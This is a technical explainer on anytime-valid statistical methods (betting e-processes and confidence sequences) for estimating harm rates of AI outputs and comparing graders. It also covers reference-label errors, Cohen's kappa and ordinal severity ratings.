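When the true mean is m, the fair bet's expected multiplier is exactly 1, while the other two methods lose money on average. Suppose the true harm rate and the candidate are both 1%, and λ is 0.5. The team then loses an average of about 3% of its stake per output with Hoeffding's factor and about 0.14% with the empirical Bernstein factor (if the prediction is 0.01 each time), but nothing with the fair bet. These losses compound over 1,000 outputs and make it harder to reject wrong candidates.

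Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that any wealth process that is fair for every distribution on [0, 1] with mean m must come from bets of this form, so the team only has to choose λ well. For a single score, *Optimal e-value testing for properly constrained hypotheses* (2024) reports that these bets are exactly the optimal class of e-values. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals can be written as special cases of betting.

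To see what a good choice looks like, suppose the scores have variance σ² and λ is small. Excluding a candidate after t scores then takes a gap of roughly log(2/alpha)/(λt) + λσ²/2 between the candidate and the average. A small bet makes the first part large, and a large bet makes the second part large. The gap is smallest when λ = √(2 log(2/alpha)/(σ²t)). The team knows neither σ² nor when it will stop, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend learning the bet as the scores arrive:

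λₜ = √[2 log(2/alpha) / (s² × t × log(t + 1))]

Here s² is the variance of the scores before output t, calculated with a starting value of 1/4 so that it is never zero. The extra logarithm keeps the interval reasonably tight over a wide range of sample sizes. The team also caps each bet at a half or three quarters of the largest bet allowed, so that no single score can reduce its wealth to zero.

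With a 1% harm rate, this rule gives a bet of about 0.33 at the thousandth output, compared with about 0.065 if the variance were 1/4. An early run of unusual scores can produce a badly sized bet, which loses money but does not affect the guarantee.

To get an interval, the team tests a fine grid of candidates in both directions, as in the previous section. The end points have no closed formula, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the surviving candidates always form an interval under this rule.

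### How wide the intervals are after 1,000 scores

The table compares the methods at 95% confidence on 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are harmful. The last two calculations assume that the harmful outputs are evenly spread. They cap λ at 0.5 for empirical Bernstein and at half the permitted limit for betting.

| Method | Guarantee | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | One planned look, approximate | 0.006 |
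| Hoeffding | One planned look | 0.043 |
| Hoeffding-style confidence sequence, tuned for 1,000 | Any stopping time | 0.048 |
| Empirical Bernstein, explicit formula of Howard and colleagues | Any stopping time | 0.029 |
| Empirical Bernstein, predictable plug-in | Any stopping time | 0.012 |
| Betting | Any stopping time | 0.010 |

The betting interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.2%. It is less than a quarter as wide as Hoeffding's interval for a single planned look, even though the team may check it after every output. For a rare harm, adapting to the variance narrows the interval far more than allowing continuous checking widens it. After these 1,000 outputs, the team can use betting to claim that the harm rate is below 3%, whereas with the Hoeffding-style sequence it can't rule out 5.8%.

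Hoeffding's interval for one look is seven times as wide as the normal approximation, so it would need about 48 times as many scores to be as narrow. A factor of 25 comes from assuming a variance of 1/4 instead of 0.0099. The remaining factor of about 2 comes from guaranteeing coverage for every distribution on [0, 1]. When about half the outputs score 1, the variance is close to 1/4, so adapting to it helps little. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting roughly matched the other methods in that case and did much better on low-variance, lopsided scores.

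A cautious team shouldn't aim for the 0.006, because nothing guarantees it. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 outputs include no harmful ones. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the normal interval would shrink to the single point 0%, which excludes the true rate. A nominal 95% interval would therefore miss the true rate at least 37% of the time, even with a single planned look. The other methods in the table don't have this defect.

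### Which average does the interval cover?

If the mean score stays the same, all three constructions cover it. Many deployed systems don't meet this condition, because users, prompts and the model change.

When the mean changes, the Hoeffding-style sequence and Howard and colleagues' empirical Bernstein sequence both cover the *running average*, the average of the expected scores so far. This is because they track the unweighted sum of the differences between each score and its own expected value.

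An interval built by betting with changing stakes can exclude the true running average. Suppose the harm rate is 0% for the first 500 outputs and 10% for the next 500, so the average over all 1,000 is 5%. The rules allow a team to bet nothing on the first half and then use λ = 1 against the candidate 5%. If 50 of the last 500 outputs are harmful, wealth ends at about 30,000, and the team excludes 5% even though it is the running average. The exclusion is valid because the team tested the false claim that the expected score was 5% on every output. The predictable plug-in interval has a similar limitation because it weights the scores unequally. When the data are score differences, this is the distinction between the *strong null* and the *weak null*, which the next section covers.

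For a fixed benchmark, the target is the average over its N items. Suppose a team grades the items in random order without repeats. Nothing is random except the order, so the team needs no assumptions about where the items came from. But the expected score changes as the team goes along, because every item it grades leaves the pool. If the candidate average is m, the expected score of the next item is

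(N × m − sum of scores so far) / (number of items left).

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use this number in place of m in each multiplier and adjust the permitted range of bets to match. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, a candidate of 1% means ten harmful outputs in total. If the first 500 items include eight, the candidate implies two among the remaining 500, so the next expected score is 0.004. An eleventh harmful output would rule the candidate out with certainty. There are also Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein versions. All of these methods need items in random order, so they don't work for a team that grades a benchmark in file order when the file is sorted by topic.

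Even if a team knows a model's exact score on a benchmark, its score on the wider population of prompts is still uncertain. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on part of a fixed pool, reserves some of alpha for this uncertainty. It treats the pool as a random sample and adds a Hoeffding margin that depends on the size of the pool, so even grading every item doesn't reduce it. If half of a 5% alpha goes to this margin, it is 0.047 for a pool of 1,000 and 0.015 for a pool of 10,000.

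The model's randomness can also change the quantity being estimated. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, give each question a probability of a correct answer and estimate the average of these probabilities. Their evaluator chooses which question to ask next, so it must weight the answers by selection probability (a later section explains how). The largest permitted bet shrinks when some questions are rarely chosen. For a candidate average of 0.5, it is 0.67 if all questions are equally likely to be chosen, but about 0.1 if the rarest one has a tenth of that chance. In some of their experiments, uniform sampling beat the more adaptive rules.

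### Log loss, cost and latency

Some useful quantities have no upper limit. For a judge that gives probabilities, *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, which goes to infinity as that probability approaches zero. Cost and latency can also be very high.

The simplest remedy is to clip the values, replacing any above a cap with the cap. All the methods above then apply, but to the clipped mean. Clipping can reverse a comparison. Suppose judge A has a log loss of 0.05 on 99% of answers and 20 on the other 1%, while judge B has a loss of 0.2 on every answer. A's average is 0.25, so B is better. With a cap of 4.6, which amounts to treating any probability below 1% as 1%, A's average falls to about 0.10 and A appears better. The team has to decide whether it cares about the difference between being badly wrong and catastrophically wrong, and it has to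 set the cap before seeing the data.

Often a different target makes more sense than a clipped mean. For latency, the team may care more about the share of responses that take over 30 seconds, which needs no cap because it is an average of zeros and ones. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also describe a bet on quantiles, which can test whether the median or the 95th percentile equals a given value. This bet needs no limit on the tails because it uses only whether each observation falls above or below that value.

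Costs and latencies can't be negative, and this alone is enough for a guarantee in one direction. For the null hypothesis that the mean is at most μ, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the multiplier

(1 − λ) + λx/μ, with λ between 0 and 1.

With a limit of 5 cents on the average cost per request and λ = 0.5, a single $10 request multiplies wealth by about 100. That is strong evidence that the average exceeds the limit, because if it were 5 cents, at most one request in 200 could cost that much. As *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains, tests like this also give lower confidence bounds for the mean. Assuming only that costs can't be negative, a team can raise an alarm that they are too high but can't certify that they are low enough.

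Certifying a low average requires an assumption about the tails. The team might assume a limit on the standard deviation or on a higher moment, such as the average of the cubed cost. *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (Clerico, 2026) shows that such limits fit the same e-process framework. In the earlier example, the rare $10,000 request gives costs a standard deviation of about $32, so assuming that it is below $1 rules the scenario out. But the 1,000 one-cent requests could occur whether or not the assumption is true, so the team can't confirm it from the data. The assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as a spending limit in the software, and in that case the team may as well use that limit as its cap.

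*Asymptotic confidence sequences* don't require a stated cap, but their guarantee is only approximate. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced them as the continuous-monitoring counterpart of the textbook interval based on the central limit theorem. Their width adapts to the variance, and they can be used for problems where no exact method is possible, including some estimates of causal effects from observational data. One simple version uses the Hoeffding-style formula but replaces the worst-case variance of 1/4 with an estimate from the data.

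The approximation improves as scores accumulate, but no one can tell from the data alone when it is good enough. Howard and colleagues warn that plugging an estimated variance into their formula doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose the team tunes the plug-in version for 1,000 outputs at a 1% harm rate. If the first 270 outputs are all harmless, the estimated variance is zero and the upper limit falls just below 1%. If the true harm rate is 1%, the probability of such a start is 6.6%, already more than the permitted 5%. Teams can wait before they start looking, but waiting doesn't make the guarantee exact. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) stresses the difference between an asymptotic sequence and an exact one that begins late.

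When scores are bounded, the team has little reason to accept this weaker guarantee. On the 1,000 outputs with ten harmful ones, the plug-in version gives a half-width of about 0.0095 when tuned for that sample, compared with 0.010 for betting.

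## How can two graders be compared on a stream of outputs?

To compare two graders, a team gives both the same outputs, scores each verdict against a reference label, and tracks the difference between the two scores. If the difference has known bounds, the methods for bounded scores apply directly. The team still has to choose how to score verdicts and decide what "better" means when each grader is stronger on different material.

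### Scoring the verdicts

If a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, A's score minus B's is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. When the only possible verdicts are "harmful" and "harmless", exactly one grader is right whenever they disagree. With three or more categories, they can disagree and both be wrong.

Some graders give probabilities. Suppose A puts the chance that an answer is harmful at 90% and B puts it at 60%. Both would call the answer harmful, so they get the same 0/1 score, but their *Brier scores* differ. The Brier score is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the grader's probability and y is 1 if the label is "harmful" and 0 if it is "harmless". On a harmful answer A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.84, and on a harmless one A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.64. A's score is 0.15 higher than B's in the first case and 0.45 lower in the second, so A does better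 on average only if more than 75% of such answers are harmful.

The Brier score is *proper*, which means that no report has a higher expected score than the true probability. Some natural-looking scores, such as 1 − |p − y|, are not proper. If 80% of answers of a certain kind are harmful, a grader that always reports 80% for them averages 0.68 under this score, while one that always reports 100% averages 0.80. Under the Brier score, the grader that reports the true probability has the higher average, 0.84 compared with 0.80.

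Proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect graders is better, as Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out for forecasters in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*. Suppose grader A gives each of a set of answers a 90% chance of being harmful, and grader B gives each 60%. The graders tie under the Brier score if 75% of the answers are harmful, and under log loss if about 77% are. If 76% are harmful, A wins on the Brier score and B wins on log loss, so the team should choose its score before it sees the results. The winning grader also may not be *calibrated*, which would require, for example, that 90% of the answers it rates at 90% are harmful. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) built separate e-values to test calibration in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*.

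A grader should be scored on the job it will do. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studies a judge that picks the best of four answers to the same prompt. Over 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random selection. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help the judge choose among answers to one prompt. For such a judge, each item should be a prompt with its four answers, and the judge should score 1 if it picks the answer that the reference ranks first.

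### An interval for the average lead

Choe and Ramdas estimate how far one forecaster is ahead of another on average. For two graders, let dᵢ be the difference between their scores on item i, and let μᵢ be its expected value given everything that came before. The team uses the running average of the dᵢ, which it observes, to estimate the running average of the μᵢ. The method works as follows when the differences are between −1 and 1.

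1. Before each item, the team predicts the next difference, usually with the average so far. V is the sum of the squared prediction errors.
2. For each λ from 0 up to (but not including) 0.5, the quantity exp(λΣ(dᵢ − μᵢ) − ψ(λ)V) is a nonnegative supermartingale, where ψ(λ) = [−log(1 − 2λ) − 2λ]/4. This is the empirical Bernstein argument again, with 2s because the differences span a range of width 2.
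3. The team spreads its stake over many values of λ. It then finds u(V), the largest value that Σ(dᵢ − μᵢ) can have while the combined wealth stays below 40.
4. After t items, the 95% interval is the average difference ± u(V)/t. The threshold is 40 because each side of the interval gets half of alpha.

The team can't calculate the wealth in step 2 because it doesn't know the μᵢ. To test whether A is ahead, it leaves them out and uses exp(λΣdᵢ − ψ(λ)V). If A's average expected lead is never positive, the sum of the μᵢ is at most zero, so leaving it out can't make the result larger. This quantity therefore never exceeds a supermartingale, which makes it an e-process. Swapping A and B gives the e-process for the other direction.

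The interval is narrow when the graders rarely disagree. If A is five percentage points ahead so far, an agreement adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to V, while a disagreement adds about 1.

Choe and Ramdas define the expected difference after both forecasts are known, so only the outcome is uncertain. With graders, most of the uncertainty is about which output arrives next, since a careful reviewer would probably label the same output the same way twice. If the label were certain and the team defined μᵢ after seeing the output and both verdicts, μᵢ would equal dᵢ, and the interval would cover a number the team already had. It makes more sense to define μᵢ before the next output is drawn. The proof allows this because it requires only bounded numbers and their expected values given the past.

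### Ten years of baseball forecasts

In their largest demonstration, Choe and Ramdas compared win probabilities published by FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website, with probabilities derived from Vegas betting odds for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The 95% interval for FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score minus that of the odds, with higher scores being better, ran from −0.00265 to about −0.0006. The e-value against the claim that the odds were no better than FiveThirtyEight was 2,979.

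That is overwhelming evidence of a very small difference. A forecaster that gives every team a 50% chance trails the odds by about 0.009, judging by the midpoint of its interval. FiveThirtyEight trails by about 0.0016, less than a fifth as much. A team comparing graders should look at the interval before paying for the winner, because even a trivial lead can produce a large e-value over a long stream.

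The method could separate the two forecasters only because it adapts to the variance. Their forecasts were usually close, so the score differences were small and the interval extended only about 0.001 either side of the average. A Hoeffding-style sequence would have been nearly 20 times as wide, too wide to separate them. A comparison of two judges built on similar models should benefit in the same way.

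The same mathematics applies to graders as to baseball forecasters, but there seems to be no published study that uses an anytime-valid method to choose between two graders of AI outputs. The available evidence comes from forecasters and from related problems. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) tests whether an update changed a model's accuracy. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges to estimate one average, but doesn't identify which judge is best. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares the accuracy of judges in pairs. Of 27 comparisons between one decision model and language-model judges, 8 showed a difference, 8 showed parity and 11 were inconclusive. With an anytime-valid comparison, researchers can respond to an inconclusive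 result by labelling more items.

Choe and Ramdas stress that their method shows only who *has done* better, and that a claim about who *will do* better also requires assuming that the future resembles the past. For graders, a change in the mix of outputs can break that assumption. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the agents' runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. The judge labelled GPT-4o was slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini on short runs (88.4% against 87.6%) and well behind it on long ones (36% against 48%). These figures don't include how often each judge wrongly passed a failed run, so they don't show which judge is more accurate.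 But they suggest that a team should repeat the comparison if its agents start taking on longer tasks.

### Better on average or better at least once

The claim "A is no better than B" has two meanings. Under the *strong null*, A is expected to do no better than B on every single item, given the past. Under the *weak null*, A's expected performance, averaged over the items so far, is no better than B's at any time. The strong null implies the weak null, but not vice versa. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster whose expected score is 1 point worse than its rival's on six days of the week and 0.1 better on Sundays. The strong null is false because of the Sundays, so a powerful test will reject it, even though nobody should prefer this forecaster.

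Henzi and Ziegel test the strong null. They divide each score difference d by the largest loss possible on that item. If A reports 90% and B reports 60%, A can lose at most 0.45, so the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λd/0.45, with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a harmful answer multiplies wealth by 1.17 and a harmless one halves it. The plain bet 1 + 0.5d would give multipliers of 1.075 and 0.775. Dividing by the possible loss lets the bettor win meaningful amounts even when the two probabilities are close together, but the real size of the bet then changes from item to item.

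Changing the size of the bet is harmless under the strong null, because no item favors A, but it can produce false alarms under the weak null. Suppose a stream alternates between chat answers, on which only B is right, and code answers, on which only A is right. The score differences are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. A's average lead is negative after every chat answer and exactly zero after every code answer, so the weak null is true. A bettor who has noticed the pattern bets nothing on chat and 0.5 on code. These bets are predictable, and wealth grows by half with every pair, reaching 1.5⁸ = 25.6 after 16 items.

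The bettor has correctly refuted the strong null, because A is better on code. But the wealth of 25.6 does not prove that A is better overall. If the bettor had bet 0.5 on every item, each pair would have multiplied wealth by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, leaving 0.1 after 16 items.

A fixed bet multiplies wealth by 1 + λdᵢ on each item, with λ held constant at any value between 0 and 1. It is safe under the weak null in general, not just in this example.

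1. The expected multiplier on item i is 1 + λμᵢ. If we divide the wealth by the product of all these expected multipliers so far, we get the wealth of an exactly fair game. By Ville's inequality, this fair wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.
2. Since 1 + z never exceeds exp(z), the product of the terms 1 + λμᵢ is at most exp(λ times the sum of the μᵢ).
3. Under the weak null the sum of the μᵢ is never positive, so the product is at most 1. The actual wealth therefore never exceeds the fair wealth, and it too has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

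If the bet varies, the exponent becomes the sum of the λᵢμᵢ, which can be positive even when the sum of the μᵢ is not. In the alternating stream, the exponent grows by 0 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 with every pair. The team can still divide its stake in advance among several fixed bets, and it can safely lower a bet as the stream goes on, but not raise one. Lowering is safe because it only gives earlier items more weight than later ones, and A was never ahead on average at any earlier point either.

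The proof also shows what a rejection means. With probability at least 95%, the fair wealth never reaches 20. In that case, whenever the actual wealth is 20 or more, the sum of the μᵢ must be positive, so A is ahead on average over the outputs seen so far. If wealth later falls to 5, the team can still conclude that A was ahead earlier, but it needs the confidence sequence to check whether A is still ahead.

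The distinction mattered when Choe and Ramdas reanalysed rainfall forecasts that Henzi and Ziegel had used to compare statistical correction methods. For one pair of methods at Frankfurt airport, they found strong evidence against the strong null but not against the weak null. One method had beaten the other at some point, but the data didn't establish that it was better on average.

The strong null suits a team that wants to know whether something ever helps. If judge A is judge B with a longer prompt, rejecting the strong null shows that the longer prompt helps in some cases, which may justify looking for those cases. Henzi and Ziegel also let the user restrict the comparison to cases that meet a condition known in advance, such as days when either forecast gives at least a 50% chance of heavy rain. A team could likewise compare graders only on medical answers. A team choosing one grader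 for everything should test the weak null.

### Thirteen wins to three

Suppose the team uses 0/1 scores and a fixed bet of 0.5 on A. Wealth grows by half when only A is right and halves when only B is right. When the graders agree, the difference in their scores is zero, so wealth stays the same.

After 15 disagreements, of which A has won 12 and lost 3, wealth is 1.5¹² × 0.5³ = 16.2. This is below 20, so the team can't yet reject the claim that A is no better on average. If A also wins the next disagreement, wealth rises to 24.3 and the team can reject it. The order of the wins and losses doesn't affect the final wealth, though a different order could have taken wealth past 20 earlier.

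This test can show only that A is better. A team that would also have declared B the winner if B had done better needs a second game that bets on B, and a threshold of 40 in each game. It would then have to wait for A's fifteenth win, because wealth is only 36.5 after the fourteenth.

The size of the lead also depends on how often the graders agree. If they disagree on one output in ten, 16 disagreements take about 160 outputs, and a record of 13 to 3 puts A about 6 percentage points ahead. If they disagree on one in fifty, 16 disagreements take about 800 outputs, and the same record puts A just over 1 point ahead. Because agreements never change the wealth, a team that skips them needs fewer human labels, as a later section explains.

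With a bet of 0.5, the e-value grows in the long run only if A wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the team expects a rate closer to 60%, it should bet about 0.2. The fixed bet does well on lopsided records. For the 15 disagreements above, it reaches 16.2, while Choe and Ramdas' e-process would reach only about 4.7 even with the best single λ (if the predicted difference is always zero). Unlike the single bet, their method gives an interval as well as a test.

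### When the reference labels are wrong

Suppose reviewers mislabel a random 10% of outputs, regardless of what the graders said. Each mistake gives one grader's win to the other, so a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 8. The team needs more data to detect the smaller lead, but it still favors the better grader.

Reviewer mistakes that favor one grader can reverse the result. Suppose graders A and B disagree on 100 outputs, and B is right on 60 of them. If the reviewers can see A's verdicts and wrongly side with A on 20 of those 60, A wins by 60 to 40. No stopping rule or e-process can detect this, because the calculation assumes the reviewers' labels are correct. Reviewers should therefore work without seeing either grader's verdict.

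Reviewers also disagree in good faith on many safety questions. If three people label each output, the team can score a grader by the share of them who agree with it. When two reviewers say "harmful" and one says "harmless", the grader that said "harmful" scores 2/3 and the other scores 1/3. The difference between the graders' scores is still bounded, so the methods still apply, and a disputed output counts for a third as much as a unanimous one. The comparison now measures how often each grader agrees with a randomly chosen one of these reviewers. Labelling more outputs narrows the interval for these three people, but it doesn't show that other reviewers would agree with them.

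When human reviewers are scarce or disagree, a panel of model judges may not be a good substitute, because agreement among the judges is poor evidence that they agree with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students and three model judges rated how thoroughly a language model had reasoned about 22 human rights cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the judges agreed with each other at 0.41 and the students at only 0.09. Yet each judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. The students' ratings were noisy and clustered near the top of the scale, so even an excellent judge's ratings might not have correlated strongly with them. The study is also too small to show that the judges were wrong.

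Statistical corrections for judge errors don't solve the problem either. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both estimate a judge's error rates from human labels, which they treat as correct. A comparison can therefore only show that A agrees more than B with these reviewers, working under these instructions. To examine whether the reviewers are right, the team can have experts review a sample of the disagreements.

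### When labels arrive late

Human labels may arrive days after the graders' verdicts. If the team samples outputs independently, it can hold each item until its label arrives and enter the items in their original order. Entering them as labels arrive is riskier because reviewers may finish the easy outputs first. If A is better on those, the team may stop in A's favor before reviewers label any hard ones.

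This problem is harder for weather forecasts, because tomorrow's weather is related to today's and a three-day forecast is still unresolved when the next two are made. Henzi and Ziegel split the stake among three games. The first uses the forecasts from days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starts on day 2, and the third starts on day 3, both also using every third forecast. Within each game, every bet is settled before the next one is placed, and the average of the three wealths is an e-value.

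Stopping doesn't cancel the bets that are still open, so wealth can fall after the team decides to stop. Henzi and Ziegel therefore give a stopping rule that assumes the open bets turn out as badly as possible. If losing would halve the wealth in its game for every open bet, the average wealth across games has to reach 40 before the team can stop and be sure of keeping 20. Choe and Ramdas give conservative e-processes for testing the weak null with delayed outcomes, but they say that constructing a more powerful e-process or a confidence sequence is still a challenge.

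Most comparisons of graders don't need this method, because the output already exists and the label just takes time to obtain. The method would matter if the label depended on later events, such as whether an agent's code change causes a failure within a month.

### When graders share their errors

Judges trained in similar ways often make the same mistakes. Ameur and colleagues cite estimates of 0.41 to 0.70 for the dependence between judges' errors, after accounting for the true outcome and the length of the run. At least two of the judges shared an underlying model. These estimates also come from the earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun.

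Shared errors don't invalidate the comparison. When both graders are wrong, the score difference is zero, and the interval gets narrower because there are fewer disagreements. But the comparison doesn't measure the mistakes they share. Grader A could be right in 13 of 16 disagreements while both graders miss half of all harmful outputs. A team that also wants to know whether the better grader is good enough should run a separate confidence sequence for each grader's accuracy, each with its own share of alpha, and will need labels on some of the outputs where the graders agree.

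Errors that a grader shares with the *reference* are more dangerous. Suppose a team labels outputs by the majority vote of A, B and a near-copy of A that always gives the same verdict as A. The majority verdict is then always A's, so B is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with A, however accurate B is. A later section covers the further problems of comparing more than two graders.

### When the target is Cohen's kappa

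Many evaluations report *Cohen's kappa* instead of plain agreement. Kappa is (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate that chance would produce if each rater kept the same overall mix of verdicts. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) used kappa to rate 54 judges against three annotators on 1,994 answers. The benchmark was the annotators' average kappa with one another, 0.801. They prefer kappa to correlation because a judge that is always too harsh can still correlate highly with human scores.

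Kappa and plain agreement can rank two judges differently. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are harmful. Judge A calls everything harmless, so it agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Judge B catches 8 of the 10 harmful outputs but also flags 12 harmless ones, so it agrees 86% of the time. Yet A's kappa is 0 and B's is 0.46. When one verdict is very common, kappa can also be low despite near-perfect agreement. The law students in Raina and colleagues' study agreed on 97% of judgments about whether a required step of reasoning was present, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.14, because chance alone would have produced about 96.5% agreement.

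An item's effect on kappa depends on how common each verdict is in the whole sample, so kappa is not an average of per-item scores and there is no score difference to bet on after each item. A cautious team can run confidence sequences for the five averages that determine the two kappas: each grader's agreement rate, each grader's flag rate and the share of harmful labels. If each sequence has a 1% error rate, all five intervals contain their true values with probability at least 95%. The team can then compute the smallest and largest difference in kappa consistent with those intervals. The resulting interval is valid but wide.

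If outputs are drawn independently from an unchanging stream, the team can also test directly which grader has the higher kappa. Since 1 − kappa equals (1 − Pₒ)/(1 − Pₑ), A has the higher kappa exactly when (1 − Pₒ for B) × (1 − Pₑ for A) is larger than (1 − Pₒ for A) × (1 − Pₑ for B). The team can estimate both products without bias from groups of three outputs. It checks which graders are wrong on the first output, then compares their verdicts on the second with the label of the third, which they can match only by chance. A gains a point if B is wrong on the first output and A's verdict on the second differs from the third label. B gains a point if the same happens with the graders' roles swapped. The difference in points lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is positive exactly when A has the higher kappa, so a fixed bet works. However, the test needs a lot of data. In the example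 with 10% harmful outputs, the best fixed bet would need roughly 1,500 groups to show that B is better, or 4,500 outputs and 3,000 labels, since the second output in each group doesn't need a label.

Teams often choose kappa to keep a judge from scoring well by calling everything harmless. A weighted score also does this, with fewer labels. Suppose the team decides before collecting any data that a correct verdict earns 1 point on a harmful output and 1/9 of a point on a harmless one. Over 100 outputs, B then scores 8 points more than A on the harmful ones and 12/9 points less on the harmless ones. With a fixed bet of 0.5 on B, wealth would typically reach 20 after about 120 labels.

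## How can ordinal and severity ratings be handled?

Many safety graders also rate how bad an output is, for example "none", "minor", "serious" or "critical". These ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they have an order but no agreed distances between them. Serious is worse than minor, but the ratings don't specify whether it is twice as bad or fifty times as bad. The methods described so far average numbers, so a team has to convert the ratings to numbers first, and its choice of numbers can decide the result.

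Suppose model C produces critical outputs 1% of the time, model S produces serious outputs 10% of the time, and all their other outputs are harmless. If the four severity levels are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, C averages 0.03 and S averages 0.2, so S looks nearly seven times as harmful. If the levels are scored 0, 1, 10 and 1,000, C averages 10 and S averages 1. C is worse exactly when one critical output counts for more than ten serious ones.

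A team can assign a number to each rating in advance, test each severity level separately, count the ratings in each category without ordering the categories, or compare outputs only by rank. Each approach tests a different null hypothesis.

### Fixed weights

The simplest approach is to give each level a weight before seeing any data and divide each weight by the largest, so that every score x lies between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the mean score is at most some limit m, and the bet 1 + λ(x − m) for bounded scores applies unchanged.

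With weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100, the two models have the same mean, but their scores vary by very different amounts:

| | Model C | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs rated serious or critical | 1% | 10% |
| Outputs rated critical | 1% | 0% |
| Mean weight | 1 | 1 |
| Mean score after dividing by 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the score | 0.0099 | 0.0009 |

C's variance is 0.01 × 1² − 0.01² = 0.0099, and S's is 0.1 × 0.1² − 0.01² = 0.0009. The number of outputs needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so C needs 11 times as many. By the normal approximation, estimating the mean weight to within 25% of its true value with 95% confidence takes about 6,100 outputs for C and about 550 for S.

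The weights also determine how much evidence each output provides. Suppose the team tests whether the mean weight is at most 0.5, which is a mean score of 0.005, with a bet of 20. A critical output then multiplies wealth by 20.9, a serious one by 2.9, a minor one by 1.1 and a harmless one by 0.9. A single critical output at the start is enough to reject, while a minor output barely changes the wealth.

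Adding a severity level can make the interval too wide to be useful, even if no output is rated at that level. Suppose the team adds "catastrophic" with a weight of 10,000 and sees no such output among 1,000. If the true catastrophic rate were 0.29%, the mean weight would be at least 29, but there would still be a 5.5% chance of seeing no catastrophic outputs. As with the rare $10,000 request, a valid 95% method therefore cannot always put the upper limit below 29 when none appear. By comparison, the ten critical outputs that model C produces in a typical 1,000 add only 1 to the mean. A team that cares about catastrophes is better off tracking their rate separately.

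Fixed weights make the most sense when they represent a real quantity, such as the cost of handling an incident. If the team tries several sets of weights and reports the one with the highest wealth, the guarantee no longer holds, just as it would not hold if the team picked the most profitable bet afterwards.

### Testing each severity level

A team can avoid choosing weights by measuring how often outputs are rated at each level or worse. Four ratings give three of these *exceedance rates*: at least minor, at least serious, and critical. Each rate is an average of zeros and ones, so the team can set a limit for each and test it with a separate betting game.

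The null hypothesis might be that at most 5% of outputs are serious or worse and at most 0.5% are critical. The team splits its stake equally between two games, one for each limit, and rejects when the total wealth reaches 20. Model S breaks the first limit and model C breaks the second. With well-chosen bets, rejection typically takes about 180 outputs for S and 1,900 for C. The team can see from the separate wealths which limit each model has broken, but couldn't tell the two models apart using the weighted mean.

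The same idea works for comparing two models on the same prompts. At each level, the team multiplies wealth by

1 + λ × (1 if C's output reaches the level, minus 1 if S's output does),

with λ between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that C reaches each level at most as often as S does. If it is true, statisticians say that S's severity *stochastically dominates* C's. Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Betting on Bets*, derive the best bet for each level. If p is the probability that only C's output reaches the level and q is the probability that only S's does, the best λ is (p − q)/(p + q). The team estimates p and q from earlier pairs and caps λ a little below 1.

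Suppose the bad outputs of C and S fall on unrelated prompts, and the team splits its stake equally among the three levels. The team has to rely on critical outputs to refute the claim that C is no worse than S at any level. With a bet of 0.9 at the critical level, it needs seven critical outputs from C and none from S, which typically takes about 700 prompts. Refuting the claim that S is no worse than C at any level takes about 80 prompts. Both claims are false, so neither model dominates the other.

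One model's severity dominates another's exactly when its mean is at least as high under every set of weights that never decreases with severity. When the team rejects both dominance claims, it learns that the ranking of C and S depends on the weights, as it did with the weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 10, 1,000. A single rejection shows only that some set of nondecreasing weights makes C worse, and the team may not agree with those weights.

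A team that wants to replace an old model usually needs the stronger claim that the new one is better at every level. To test this, Arnold and colleagues take the *smallest* wealth across the levels. The null hypothesis is now that the new model is no better on at least one level. The wealth at that level is an e-process, and the minimum can't exceed it, so the team doesn't have to split alpha between the levels. Arnold and colleagues prove that no other e-process grows faster in the long run if the new model is better by some margin at every level.

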